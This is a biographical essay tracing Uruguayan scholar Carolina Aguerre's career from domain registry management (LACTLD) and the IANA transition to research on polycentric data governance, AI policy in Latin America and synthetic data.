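# Carolina Aguerre: from internet governance to AI governance

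## Education, academic posts and fellowships

Carolina Aguerre is a Uruguayan social scientist who studies how people and institutions govern the internet and artificial intelligence, mostly in Latin America. She is associate professor in the Department of Humanities and Communication at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay (UCU) and directs the Diploma in Internet Governance (DiGI), a course for Latin America and the Caribbean. From 2011 to 2016 she managed LACTLD, the association of the region's national domain registries. In her UCU profile, she describes her subject as the governance of "general purpose technologies such as the Internet and AI". She is interested in what happens when Latin American countries adopt standards, organisations and policies that mostly began in the global North.

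She has no engineering degree. She trained in communication and then in social science, and came to the internet through its institutions.

### What internet governance is

Internet governance means the rules, standards and institutions through which governments, companies, engineers and civil society run the internet. Its oldest part concerns addresses. Each place on the network has a number, and the domain name system matches these numbers to memorable names, so that ucu.edu.uy leads to only one place. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the system worldwide. Separate organisations in each country run the national endings, such as .uy for Uruguay, which are called country-code top-level domains (ccTLDs).

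Most researchers now define internet governance much more broadly. The Centre for Global Cooperation Research's *Abschlussbericht/Berichtszeitraum 2018-2024*, the final report of a German institute where Aguerre later held a fellowship, divides the subject into three parts: hardware such as cables and satellites, technical standards such as the domain name system, and rules for the data and content that flow over both, including those on privacy, hate speech and electronic commerce. Aguerre (2021), in *La relevancia de la educación en Gobernanza de Internet en la región*, a set of lecture slides, similarly distinguished a narrow approach, confined to infrastructure and critical resources, from a broad one that includes economics, security and human rights. The distinction matters for her own career because AI fits easily into the broad approach but has little to do with domain names.

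Internet governance became an academic subject because of the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Tunis meeting left ICANN in charge of domain names and led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where governments, companies, civil society and engineers debate policy but take no binding decisions. Many academics had taken part in the summit alongside civil society groups. According to Mueller (2017), one of the founders of the field, they saw a new area of research in it but realised after Tunis that this research had "no natural home" in universities. In June 2006, about 40 academics from 20 countries met in Kurort Rathen, a village in eastern Germany, and their meeting led to the Global Internet Governance Academic Network, or GigaNet. GigaNet held its first symposium in Athens in November 2006,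 alongside the first IGF. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that helped to run the symposium, counted more than 80 attendees. Aguerre took up the subject the following year, when the academic field barely existed.

### Degrees and the doctoral thesis

Her first degree was a *licenciatura* in social communication from UCU, where she also began to teach, according to Kweksilber's *Entrevista a Carolina Aguerre*. The interview, published in June 2012 in *Dixit*, the university's communication journal, gives no year for the degree. Aguerre then took a master's in Communication, Culture and Society at Goldsmiths College, University of London, in 2001–2002. Between 2004 and 2006 she was in charge of cooperation projects on sustainable development, governance and human rights at the British Embassy in Uruguay.

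Aguerre has given two dates for her entry into internet governance. In *Carolina Aguerre*, her speaker profile for the 2016 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), she puts it at 2004, during preparations for the second half of the World Summit. In the 2012 interview she put it at 2007. She said that Hernán Galperin, who taught at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, had told her he wanted to cover the topic in one of his courses. She found it interesting but was unsure how they could approach it. Then she got the chance to attend the second IGF. Her interest grew from there, especially after a Korean doctoral student presented a thesis on why some countries' domain registries lean towards the market and others towards the state. She may well have had some contact with the summit in 2004 while at the embassy, but 2007 is the better date for the start of her research.

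Galperin became her thesis supervisor at the Faculty of Social Sciences of the University of Buenos Aires. She held a doctoral fellowship from CONICET, Argentina's national research council, at the Centre for Technology and Society (CETyS) of Galperin's university. She started fieldwork in 2008.

Aguerre attended a seminar at Oxford in 2008, according to UCU, which is the only source for it. The seminar was part of a programme in comparative media law and policy that Oxford shared with the University of Pennsylvania. Her attendance at a second Oxford seminar, in 2010, is better documented. This was the Oxford Internet Institute's summer programme, where doctoral students present their theses to one another and to senior researchers. *OII Summer Doctoral Programme 2010 (Last Call!)* (2010) gives the dates as 5–16 July. The institute's *Reflecting on the Summer Doctoral Programme* (2010) includes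 comments from that year's students, among them Aguerre, who wrote that it was "Definitely a great input for my dissertation."

Her thesis, titled *Políticas nacionales sobre la gobernanza de Internet* in 2012, examined how the internet's institutions began and developed in Argentina and Brazil. She had noticed that neighbouring countries had built quite different organisations to run their national domains, even though the internet is much the same technology everywhere. A central committee with members from government, business and civil society oversaw .br in Brazil, while Argentina's foreign ministry had run .ar until a couple of months before the interview. Argentina's commercial internet had grown a great deal, but the Argentines who took part in international governance debates were badly divided.

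She compared the two countries by tracing the communities of academics, companies and civil society groups that had spread the internet there in the 1980s and 1990s. She wrote of national "governance" rather than government because the state was only one of the parties. Her main concept was the "organisational field", taken from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. It describes a set of organisations that deal with one another repeatedly, depend on one another to survive, and in doing so set the terms of their relations. Education has such a field, with schools and universities that everyone recognises, but she thought the internet did not have one yet, or at least not a settled one.

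When Kweksilber asked whether she could share any conclusions, Aguerre answered that the internet breaks with older models of governance at the global level, but that within a country, existing politics and habits of regulating media and technology influence the direction the domain registry takes. This answer was provisional, and she may have revised it in the three years before she finished her thesis. CONICET's repository lists five of her works under *Aguerre Regusci, Carolina Inés*, but not the thesis. In her current research statement at UCU, she asks nearly the same question about AI as well as the internet: how does a technology from elsewhere acquire local institutions?

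UCU dates Aguerre's doctorate to 2015. *Internet policy formation in Latin America* (Aguerre and Galperin, 2015) came out as a CETyS working paper in April of that year. The title page of the version issued in June through the University of Pennsylvania still lists her as a doctoral candidate, "ABD" (all but dissertation). If that page was up to date, she received the degree in the second half of the year.

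### GigaNet

GigaNet is a volunteer association of researchers. Its main event is an annual symposium held the day before each IGF opens, and its members also organise regional meetings and share course syllabuses. They first studied names, addresses and protocols, but the network now treats internet governance as an umbrella term that also covers platforms, big data and the geopolitics of technology.

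Aguerre presented a paper from her thesis research, on the internet communities of Argentina and Brazil, at GigaNet's sixth symposium in September 2011. An early Internet Governance Forum biography, written while she ran LACTLD, lists GigaNet among her affiliations. She chaired the network's Outreach Committee from 2015 to 2019, according to the list of past officers attached to Mueller's history, which the network has kept adding to since 2017.

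GigaNet now describes the committee as forming partnerships with universities and policy bodies and controlling who may use the network's name for an event. Its chair has a seat on the eight-member steering committee, the association's governing body. Terms last two years, and the rules discourage anyone from holding one position for more than two terms, which is about how long Aguerre served. For about the first year she was also still managing LACTLD, one of the organisations that the network's members study. She was not on the steering committee in October 2026. Her later biographies at UCU and the IGF omit the post, which is a little odd because it is among the better documented ones.

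### San Andrés, the Universidad Católica and the diploma

Aguerre's affiliation with CETyS began before 2016, the starting date UCU gives. She held her doctoral fellowship there, Kweksilber introduced her as a CETyS researcher in 2012, and the 2015 working paper carries the centre's name. Her standing there probably changed in 2016. She left LACTLD that year, and by September she was on CETyS's board of directors, according to *AGUERRE Caroline*, a speaker biography from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. She was also a professor at San Andrés, specifically an adjunct professor according to the GISWatch biography *Carolina Aguerre*.

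Her title at the centre became more senior after that. A biography from Programa FRIDA, a Latin American fund for internet projects, dates from 2021 or soon after and lists her as co-director. More recent biographies, such as the Internet Governance Forum's *Aguerre, Carolina*, list her as honorary co-director, while UCU lists her only as an "affiliated researcher". These two descriptions are compatible, and the International Institute of Communications' *Carolina Inés Aguerre Regusci* gives both.

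She studied at UCU, and from 2007 she taught there as a visiting professor in the master's in organisational studies. The university gives no starting date for her associate professorship. Her Programa FRIDA biography lists San Andrés and Duisburg but no post at UCU, and in 2023 she joined the research support unit of UCU's vice-rector for research, so the appointment most likely came between the two. She also lectures as a guest at San Andrés and on AI4Gov, a master's programme that four European universities run together.

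DiGI connects the two universities, and sources disagree about when it began and where it belongs. Her profile for the 2016 IGF already lists her as its academic director "at CETYS", while most later biographies give the date as 2017. Both dates are right, because she held the title before the course had any students. CETyS was advertising the course in April 2017, in an announcement that Estrada (2017), in *Diplomatura en Gobernanza de Internet (CETyS / CABASE)*, forwarded to a regional mailing list. CABASE is the Argentine internet industry's chamber. *Diploma in Internet Governance Grants (CETyS / CABASE)* (Aguero Minano, 2017), a message to another list, gave 19 May as the deadline for scholarship applications, and the organisers planned to notify the winners three days later.

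The course began at San Andrés and later moved to UCU. According to Aguerre's slides from February 2021, the first two editions were held on the San Andrés campus in 2017 and 2018. The third took place in Bento Gonçalves, Brazil, in 2019, with the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul. The fourth ran online in 2020–21, with a meeting planned for July 2021 in Tepoztlán, Mexico. San Andrés was a partner in all four. By the sixth edition, in October and November 2023, UCU was the host and had received a grant of US$9,220 for it, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *DiGI* page. UCU correctly writes that Aguerre has organised the diploma since 2017 and that it sits in the UCU Graduate School, but a reader could easily conclude from this that the diploma had always been there.

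The course is for academics and practitioners from Latin America and the Caribbean. In the slides, Aguerre argued that the region needed it because too few people there understood the politics and practice of internet governance, and there were no accredited places to learn it. She also said that countries had trouble putting their own problems on the agenda of international meetings, and that specialists found it hard to connect the traditional agenda with the wider disruption from digital technology. Students first learn the technical and institutional foundations, then how to analyse the legal and economic effects of the internet's growth and how to take part in policy processes at home and abroad.

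Another stated aim is to analyse "emerging technologies" such as AI, the internet of things and blockchain, and their impact on internet governance. So by early 2021 Aguerre was teaching AI as an influence on internet governance, not yet as a field with its own institutions. The slides do not show whether AI was in the syllabus from the start.

### Duisburg

Aguerre was a senior research fellow at the University of Duisburg-Essen's Centre for Global Cooperation Research from 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2021, according to the centre's final report. The German research ministry funded the centre to bring in scholars from abroad. Aguerre stayed for sixteen months, longer than most of the 69 fellows in that funding period. Her project was titled "Internet governance and data issues: future paths of cooperation mechanisms?"

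Her status after that is less certain. UCU lists her as a senior associate fellow since 2022, with no end date. In the University of Groningen's interview *A polycentric approach makes it more challenging for regimes to control* (2024), the editors date her affiliation to 2020–2023. Programa FRIDA calls her an associate researcher in 2021, when she was still a full fellow according to the centre's own record. The centre's list covers only residential fellows, so it can confirm the dates of the first period but not the second.

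The fellowship shifted her attention from domain names and registries to data. She told the Groningen interviewer that in 2020 she began talking with two colleagues at the centre, Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn and Jan Aart Scholte, about how data was changing all kinds of governance, not only internet governance. Scholte suggested polycentric theory, which deals with governance by many overlapping centres of authority, with none in charge of the rest. The three held workshops in 2021 and later edited a book together, defining data broadly enough to include AI. Around the same time she joined the advisory board of a research group on data and power at the University of Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab.

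In 2020, the year she arrived in Duisburg, Aguerre was also a member of UNESCO's expert group on the ethics of AI, which suggests that her turn to AI did not begin there.

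## Managing LACTLD and serving in internet governance bodies

Aguerre joined LACTLD, which works for domain registries, in August 2011. She had been studying registries for about four years and had not yet finished her doctorate.

### Registries and their association

A ccTLD registry keeps the database of every name under a national ending and runs the servers that direct computers to those names. When a shop in Montevideo wants an address ending in .uy, the registry checks that the name is free, records the holder and adds the entry. It also decides who may register, what a name costs and how to settle disputes.

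Very different kinds of organisations run the region's national domains. In the seventh edition of its magazine, LACTLD (2015) reported that a university ran Guatemala's .gt and a non-profit ran El Salvador's .sv. The eighth edition (LACTLD, 2016) covered the Caribbean, where a telephone company had created Aruba's .aw and a government ministry managed Anguilla's .ai. Most registries in the region are small. At the end of 2015, the six largest held 94% of the region's 8.3 million national domain names.

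De La Parra (2012), in *Meet LACTLD*, wrote that the registries already needed to talk to one another but had no formal way to do it. They founded LACTLD in 1998, during the international meetings that led to ICANN's creation later that year, and gave the association legal form in Montevideo in 2006. In slides that Aguerre presented in Montevideo, LACTLD (2013) listed 26 full members, all registries from the region, and seven affiliates, including the registries for .com, .org and Spain's .es. It trained its members, coordinated their policies and represented them in international forums.

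LACTLD's members elect a board of five for three-year terms at a general assembly. A separate commission of three oversees the finances, and a general manager runs the office. Aguerre (2012) reported in *LACTLD Update* that the assembly in Quito had just elected a board from the registries of Colombia, Chile, Ecuador, the Dominican Republic and Brazil. She was then writing a thesis about Argentina and Brazil while answering to people from the organisations she was studying. This must have given her unusual access, but it may also have made it harder for her to criticise them.

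Sources call Aguerre both general manager and executive director of LACTLD. Kweksilber used "executive director" in 2012, as did LACNIC, the region's registry for internet numbers, in 2014. LACTLD printed "General Manager" under her columns, and its board used that title when it announced her successor, so it is the better choice. Both titles probably referred to the same job, because the magazine used both for her successor in one issue.

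### Training, information and security

Much of the work was training. A policy workshop in Quito in May 2012 drew 45 people, who discussed changing regulation and RFC 1591, a 1994 document on what a national registry owes its local community. LACTLD also surveyed its members' technical capacity to find out what else they needed, and about half replied. Security was their main concern, and 62.5% of the respondents had not yet adopted DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets a computer check that information about a domain name is genuine. A shortage of trained staff was the main obstacle.

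LACTLD planned a workshop in Asunción that October on introducing DNSSEC for Paraguay's .py domain. Progress was slow. By September 2015, 13 members, almost half of the total, had adopted DNSSEC, and Paraguay was still working on it.

The association also gathered statistics and published them in its magazine, the *LACTLD Report*, which Arce (2013) announced on a mailing list in January. Aguerre sat on the editorial board, wrote columns and interviewed other specialists. The association's figures showed annual growth in the region's domain names falling from 21.6% in January 2012 to 14.8% that December. Growth was 6.7% in the year to June 2015, excluding Argentina, where the registry had lost a large share of its roughly three million names after it began to charge for them.

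LACTLD led a project, sponsored by ICANN, to help registries cope with this. In its report, LACTLD warned them about competition from new domain endings and about apps and social networks, which let people use the internet without a website of their own. Aguerre summarised the advice of the project's consultant, Wim Degezelle, in her magazine. In his view, registries that had grown by 20% a year had paid too little attention to keeping their existing customers. They now needed quicker payment systems, more resellers and, in some cases, looser rules on who could register.

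Aguerre also wrote a more political column, on security cooperation, which LACTLD printed in the sixth edition in mid-2015. It followed a conference in The Hague at which diplomats had shown growing interest in treaties against cyberattacks. Aguerre doubted that treaties would work, because attackers can disguise themselves and because, she wrote, government agencies did not carry out the attacks between states. The second claim is too sweeping, since government agencies have carried out some of them.

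She also thought a treaty could discourage security research. Her example was the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 41 states control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to their list. James Gannon, an expert she cited, said the definition was broad enough to cover many antivirus programs and firewalls.

She thought existing treaties could deal with some of the problem, but that other parts needed more specific measures. She pointed to the region's computer emergency response teams, more than 63 groups of specialists who handle attacks on the networks of a country or company. Experts at the 2014 IGF had concluded that these teams succeed when they cooperate voluntarily, as equals, and trust each other. At LACTLD's workshop in Lima in May 2015, half a dozen registries compared their experiences of working with the teams.

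### The transfer of the IANA functions

The largest policy question of her time at LACTLD concerned the IANA functions, the technical tasks of maintaining the internet's central registers of names, numbers and protocols. The important one for a national registry is the root zone, the master list of top-level domains. If Uruguay's registry moves its servers, someone has to change the entry for .uy in this list, or computers elsewhere will look for .uy domains in the wrong place.

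ICANN's *Cross Community Working Group (CWG) Charter* (2014) describes how three organisations shared the work. ICANN operated the functions under contract, the company VeriSign maintained the root zone, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, acted as administrator. This gave one government a formal position over the root zone, a list that every country depended on.

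NTIA announced in March 2014 that it wanted to give up this role and asked ICANN to organise the search for a replacement. Any replacement plan had to have broad support, strengthen multistakeholder governance, keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy the users of the IANA services and keep the internet open. NTIA ruled out any plan that would replace it with governments or an intergovernmental body.

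In June 2014 ICANN proposed a coordination group to assemble one plan from three parts. Engineers would write the part on protocols, the regional number registries the part on numbers, and the domain name community the part on names, which was the hardest. Five ICANN bodies approved the charter of a working group on names between August and October 2014.

The working group argued over whether to take the IANA functions away from ICANN. Aguerre explained in the magazine that supporters of a fully independent organisation worried that, if the service deteriorated, ICANN would be judging its own performance and it would be difficult to move the work elsewhere. Their opponents wanted to keep the arrangement simple, and objected that every overseer needs an overseer of its own and the chain had to stop somewhere.

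In June 2015 the group settled on a compromise in which a separate legal entity, Post-Transition IANA (PTI), would perform the IANA functions as an affiliate of ICANN and under contract to it. Aguerre called this an intermediate position that protected independence without too much bureaucracy.

The coordination group published the combined plan on 31 July 2015 and took comments until 8 September. Meanwhile, NTIA extended ICANN's contract to 30 September 2016 because another group was still working on ICANN's accountability. Once the American contract ended, ICANN's participants would need another way to restrain it. The accountability group's August 2015 draft would have let them reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove its directors.

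ICANN's board accepted the accountability proposal in Marrakech on 10 March 2016 and sent it to NTIA. In August, ICANN registered Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) as a company in California. The contract with the United States government expired on 1 October 2016, a change internet users would not have noticed.

### The April 2014 interview

Aguerre set out her own view of the transfer within weeks of the announcement, in LACNIC's *Carolina Aguerre (LACTLD): “We are Faced with an Historic Opportunity”* (2014). She began with four principles from the internet's engineering:

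- **Openness:** people can build on the network without asking for permission.
- **Redundancy:** there are several routes and copies, so one failure does not stop everything.
- **Interoperability:** different networks and machines can work together.
- **End-to-end design:** the intelligence sits in the devices at the edges, and the network mainly carries data between them.

Two years before, she had illustrated redundancy to Kweksilber by saying that nobody would have heard the radio if someone had bombed the BBC during the Second World War, whereas the internet has servers in many places.

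From these principles she moved to net neutrality, the rule that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. She argued that it makes users more equal and helps protect freedom of expression, and she noted that it was central to Brazil's new law on internet rights. A network can work perfectly well technically and still treat people unfairly. Aguerre seems to have recognised this, because she added a second level of principles that concern the user as a citizen with rights, including privacy, free expression, and social, economic and cultural development.

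She called the transfer a "historic opportunity", but expected it to have little effect on how the root of the internet was run unless people had the motivation, institutional support and money to take part.

She also said the process should bring in groups from outside ICANN, but that they had to be "organized" to be legitimate and representative. One argument for this is that someone who speaks for an association can consult its members and answer to them. But the requirement also favours those who already have an association, such as the registries that employed her, over ordinary users who have none.

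### Her part in the transfer

The working group on names did not apply her condition strictly. Anyone could join as a participant and speak at its meetings, including people who represented nobody, but only members appointed by the five ICANN bodies could take part in formal decisions. ICANN's *Members and Participants (formerly 'Observers')* lists 18 members and 137 participants. Aguerre is participant number 41, under LACTLD's name, so she could argue for a position but had no formal say in the outcome.

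Aguerre filed her statement of interest, a form in which participants disclose their affiliations, for this group. An earlier drafting team, which ICANN's *CWG Charter Drafting Team* dates to July and August 2014, had written only the charter. In *Carolina Aguerre SOI*, she said that she was not representing anyone in ICANN's policy process, but that her duties included reporting to the region's registries on developments that affected them. She also listed three committees or working groups of the ccNSO, the body through which national registries take part in ICANN. One dealt with the ccNSO's programme and another with internet governance.

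Aguerre's main contribution was probably reporting back to members. In 2015 LACTLD held two webinars and one in-person meeting to discuss the proposals with them, and she explained each stage in the magazine. She also submitted the association's comment on the combined plan, one of 159 that the coordination group received. In it, she supported the plan with a few reservations. She wanted the accountability group to adopt the names group's conditions. She also wanted clearer terms for the IANA trademarks and domain name, and some assurance that the staff's expertise would not be lost in the change.

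Her evidence that the region's registries agreed was fairly thin. She wrote that LACTLD had received no complaints and that nearly all its members also belonged to the ccNSO, which had fully backed the names proposal. That shows an absence of opposition, but some of the smaller registries may not have followed the debate closely enough to have an opinion.

After the Marrakech meeting, Aguerre described the agreement as proof of what multistakeholder governance could achieve, but she acknowledged that not everyone was happy. The governments had split over a recommendation on how ICANN's board should treat their advice, and in the end they merely declined to object. She wrote that ICANN should not ignore such differences.

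### The Internet Governance Forum

In 2012 the IGF's secretariat chose Aguerre as one of eight people worldwide to represent the academic and technical community on its Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which advises the UN secretary-general on the forum's programme.

Aguerre told Kweksilber that the forum had a credibility problem. Within two or three years of its creation, civil society groups and governments outside the main powers had begun to suspect that participation was for show and that others decided everything elsewhere. In 2011 India, Brazil and South Africa had proposed a model closer to the United Nations, in which states would speak for their countries. Aguerre thought this model did not fit the internet's history, because universities, companies and volunteers had built most of the internet. But she said that rich countries had more influence in the existing system, and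 she was most interested in the countries with less.

Her biographies usually date her MAG service to 2012–2014, and one mentions a second period without giving dates. The Internet Governance Forum's biography of her as a member gives no dates. By September 2016 the ITU was describing her as a former member, so any second period had either ended by then or began later.

In her last column as manager, in the spring of 2016, Aguerre reported that the UN had renewed the forum's mandate for another ten years. She named three issues that would matter to Latin America, none of them AI: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, a possible single digital market for the region, and the openness of the internet.

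### After LACTLD

Her term ended on 31 March 2016. Neylon reported in *LACTLD Appoints Andrés Piazza General Manager* (2016) that her successor, Piazza, came from LACNIC and worked beside her for the last two weeks. Piazza praised the previous management and noted that LACTLD had stabilised its finances in recent years. He also inherited a strategic plan for 2016–2018 and four working groups, on technical, policy, commercial and legal matters, all of which LACTLD had launched that February.

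Aguerre kept some ties to LACTLD after leaving. In the magazine's ninth edition, from October 2016, LACTLD (2016) introduced her as a consultant who led its part in a study of the region's domain name industry. ICANN had commissioned the study to find the industry's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers covered 40 countries and territories and looked at 12 of them in detail.

They also asked where the region's most popular websites were hosted. Only 8% were hosted in the country where they were popular and another 2% elsewhere in the region, while 53% were hosted in the United States. Aguerre warned that local companies might be reselling foreign cloud services, which would distort the figures. Even so, the result suggested that Latin America had its own domain names but relied on other countries for much of the infrastructure behind them. She wrote about the domain name market again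 in a 2024 article.

Aguerre raised infrastructure again on 23 June 2025, when she spoke by video at the Latin American session of the IGF's twentieth meeting. Several speakers were frustrated with the forum. Raúl Echeverría, who heads a regional internet industry association, complained of political discussions that never reached a conclusion. According to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #16 IGF Lac Space* (2025), Aguerre said people could not keep repeating the same arguments "when this world has changed, when the Internet has changed". She argued that dialogue was no longer enough and that the region needed joint projects, including shared infrastructure.

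## What her publications show about the turn to AI

Aguerre published her first work on AI in 2020, after writing about young people's use of technology, domain registries and digital trade. She has continued to write about the internet, and most of her main works since then are more about data or internet institutions than about AI.

### Before 2020

Some of her early work was about people who use technology rather than the institutions that govern it. Kweksilber listed a 2010 conference paper, with six co-authors, on the difficulty of studying how low-income young people in Argentine cities adopt information technology. Aguerre had also written a chapter with Rosalía Winocur on technology adoption among Latin American youth. Her first piece on internet governance seems to have been a note for *Dixit* after the 2007 IGF, in which she named access, diversity, openness and security as the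 main themes of the debate.

She then wrote about registries for most of a decade, in her thesis and in her columns for LACTLD. In September 2016, after she had left the association, the ITU listed her interests as critical internet infrastructure and the development of digital markets in Latin America. In 2019 she published an article on digital trade in the region. Such trade depends on data crossing borders, and she later cited the article when discussing who should regulate those flows. Her interest in data therefore began at least a year before Duisburg.

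The 2012 interview also contains hints of this turn, though Aguerre did not mention AI. When Kweksilber asked why communication students should learn about internet governance, Aguerre answered that they needed to know how much data mining lay behind the applications they used, and that Google's robots could keep the results for twenty years.

She also compared the internet with older technologies. Academics were debating whether the internet's institutions were coming to resemble those of the mid-nineteenth century, when states created the International Telecommunication Union so that their networks could connect. Aguerre thought the internet was different because it included participants other than states. But she already saw it as one of several disruptive technologies, so she did not have to change field to study AI.

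### The first work on AI

Her earliest publication on AI appears to be *Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Aguerre, Amunategui and colleagues, 2020), a 257-page book in Spanish on ethics, governance and policy. She edited it for the Universidad de San Andrés, and twelve other people contributed.

UCU's catalogue does not name a research project behind the book. CETyS, her centre at San Andrés, published other work on the subject. Its paper *The Colombian case* lists discrimination and threats to civil liberties and security as the main risks of AI for Latin America. To put ethical principles into practice, it recommends collaborative governance, in which public bodies and outside groups make decisions together. This is close to the multistakeholder model that Aguerre knew from internet governance.

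She was also advising on AI outside the university. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) was starting an initiative to run pilot AI projects and develop ethical assessment tools for governments, entrepreneurs and civil society. In *fAIr LAC*, the technical note that presented the initiative, the bank thanked Aguerre as a member of its advisory group. Another member, Constanza Gómez-Mont, also contributed to Aguerre's book. The note is most likely the one on fAIr LAC that a catalogue entry from IDB (2020) dates to January 2020. The advisers must have done their work before then, so Aguerre was probably involved with AI by 2019.

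Academic publishing is slow, which is another reason to date the start of her turn to AI before 2020. Her book on data governance, for example, came out three years after the workshops it was based on. The catalogue dates the AI volume only to 2020, so it is unclear whether it came out before or after her appointment to UNESCO's expert group that year.

### Three works on other subjects

Aguerre kept writing about her older subjects alongside AI. Her Internet Governance Forum biography highlights three articles from 2020 onwards, and none has AI in its title.

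She published the first, *The who, the what and the how*, in the journal *PoliTICs* in the same year as the AI volume. It maps internet governance in Latin America by the people and groups who take part, the issues they deal with and the mechanisms they use. A map like this helps show who is involved, but not necessarily how much influence they have.

In 2023 she published a case study of "Por Mi Barrio" ("For My Neighbourhood"), a city app in Montevideo, in the *Information Systems Journal*. She used it to examine the governance of civic technology and open government. She had brought a similar interest in institutions to her thesis, which compared two countries. Findings from one app in Montevideo may not apply to cities with weaker public institutions.

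In the 2024 article, in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, she returned to domain names. She examined consolidation and concentration among top-level domains and the legacy of the "long tail", the idea that a digital market has room for many small sellers beside a few large ones. She knew the problem from LACTLD, where a few large registries had dominated the region.

### Polycentric governance

Her largest work of these years is *Global digital data governance* (Aguerre, Campbell-Verduyn and Scholte, 2024), an edited book on how to describe, explain and judge the rules that govern the production, circulation and use of digital data. The editors thought existing research was too divided, because lawyers, engineers and political scientists each studied their own part of the subject, mostly within one country. So they asked specialists from several disciplines to apply one idea, polycentric governance,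 to cases they knew. The editors presented the book at the IGF (2022), before publication.

Michael Polanyi used the term "polycentric" in 1951 to explain why cooperation breaks down when a single centre tries to direct everything, as in a command economy. From the 1960s, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom defined it more precisely, calling governance polycentric when it has several decision-making centres that are independent of one another, in law or in practice. Researchers have since used this definition to study forests, rivers and the climate.

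Aguerre and her co-editors preferred a third version, which they call "ordered chaos". They thought the Ostroms had paid too much attention to individual decision-makers and too little to the larger forces that push them all in similar directions. These forces include capitalism, shared norms and professional habits.

In a chapter she wrote alone, Aguerre tested how well seven attributes of polycentric governance fitted the governance of data. Scholte had listed them in earlier work to describe the governance of the internet's names and numbers. In this kind of governance, authority extends across local, national and global levels and across different sectors. It is scattered, and the arrangements keep changing. Mandates overlap, the ranking of institutions is ambiguous, and nobody has final authority. The link between her old subject and her newer one is quite direct here, because she used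 the same theory for both.

#### An example: shutting down the internet

A government that wants to cut its citizens off from the internet can order the country's internet providers to stop the service or, less drastically, to block certain websites and messaging apps. Some providers may not comply fully, despite the government's formal authority, and users look for other routes, often using encryption. Companies based abroad can ignore the order because the government has little power over them. In some countries, Meta's platforms are practically the whole internet for many people, which draws a foreign company into the dispute even if it would prefer to stay out.

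Aguerre's main case was Russia, which had been restricting data flows since about 2013 and tightened its controls after invading Ukraine in 2022. It still could not stop all data from entering and leaving the country. She concluded that governments may have the power to order a shutdown but lack the authority and legitimacy to make it complete. She also noted that governments have adapted and now block particular applications more often than they try to disconnect everyone.

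She accepted that a state can do more damage to a network than a company or a civic group. This qualification matters more than she allows, because a government that wants to stop a protest does not need to cut off every user. If it can silence most of them for a few days, the remaining centres of authority may not make much difference.

#### An objection and her reply

Some critics see scattered authority as a weakness and want to fix it. In 2021 UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, proposed a new international institution for data governance.

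Transfers between Europe and the United States show why this might appeal. The European Union's highest court restricted them in 2015 and again in 2020 because it thought American privacy protections were too weak. The European Union wants to keep privacy out of trade agreements, while the United States prefers to treat such transfers as a matter of trade, which would give the World Trade Organization a role. That organization's rules predate the internet era and it is uncertain whether they apply, so nobody is clearly in charge when a company moves customer records from Ireland to California.

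Aguerre replied that the dispute arises because data has no single purpose, not because organisations are badly designed. Some data is personal and some is commercially confidential, and people use it for research, policing, trade and much else. An institution suited to one of these purposes would probably handle the others poorly.

Her reply is a good argument against a single regulator for all data, but a weaker one against UNCTAD's actual proposal, which she described as a call for centralisation. UNCTAD wanted the new institution to include both governments and other stakeholders, and such a body could coordinate the existing centres without replacing them.

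#### How far the idea goes

The editors did not claim that polycentric governance is good or that power within it is equal. They reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65% of the global cloud infrastructure market at the start of 2023. Aguerre called the cloud a clear case of centralisation, and so a counter-example to her own argument.

Another of her cases, the QUIC protocol, is harder to classify. Google began developing QUIC in about 2012 to reduce delays in internet traffic. People around the world were already using it in the Chrome browser before Google took it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical standards. The engineers there improved it and made it an official standard. Aguerre presented this as polycentric because several groups contributed, but one company had made the first and probably most important decision.

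Her method could not settle such questions. She chose cases to illustrate the seven attributes and said the selection was not comprehensive. These cases show that the concept fits some data governance, but not that it fits better than the alternatives. The editors listed about ten alternatives, including "regime complex" and "patchwork". They preferred "polycentrism" partly because it helps different disciplines talk to one another and partly because it is short and easy to remember.

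AI is a small part of the book. In the introduction, Aguerre and her colleagues list it among the technologies that produce and use digital data, and in her own chapter Aguerre mentions it only in passing. Janet Hui Xue, another researcher at the Duisburg centre, wrote the chapter on AI. She describes how the Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality in an algorithm meant to detect childcare benefit fraud, for which the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021. She also cites research showing that Western ideas of algorithmic fairness do not transfer easily to India. This question about AI, which Xue raises, is very close to the one Aguerre asks about registries.

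### Synthetic data and Brazil's payment system

Aguerre came closer to the subject of AI in November 2025 with *Synthetic Dreams, Real Frictions*, an essay on synthetic data that she published on the website Bot Populi with Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn, Marc Lenglet and Edemilson Paraná. Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates after learning the patterns in real ones. A bank could use them to test a fraud detector without exposing its customers' real payments. The essay opens by quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that he was "pretty confident that soon all data will be synthetic data".

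Aguerre and her three co-authors objected to a claim they found common among institutions in the global North: that poorer countries suffer from a "data drought" which synthetic data could relieve. They called synthetic data "fictions" because people construct them from a model's assumptions. The "frictions" arise when people try to use the data in real institutions.

Their evidence came from PIX, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank opened in November 2020. By 2024 it handled more than six billion transactions a month, about three quarters of the country's financial transactions. It gave many Brazilians their first regular contact with formal finance. Uruguay began to accept PIX payments from Brazilian visitors in 2025.

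PIX had plenty of data but not enough people to analyse it. In interviews for the paper in 2024, Latin American financial regulators said that shortages of staff and machine-learning expertise held them back far more than any lack of data. Many experienced employees had retired from Brazil's central bank. One PIX official said that the predictive work it needed to improve was "already being addressed through real data".

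The authors added that synthetic data can reproduce the biases of the original records, may still reveal sensitive information, and take a lot of energy to generate. But they saw some value in using synthetic data to train fraud detectors and test security.

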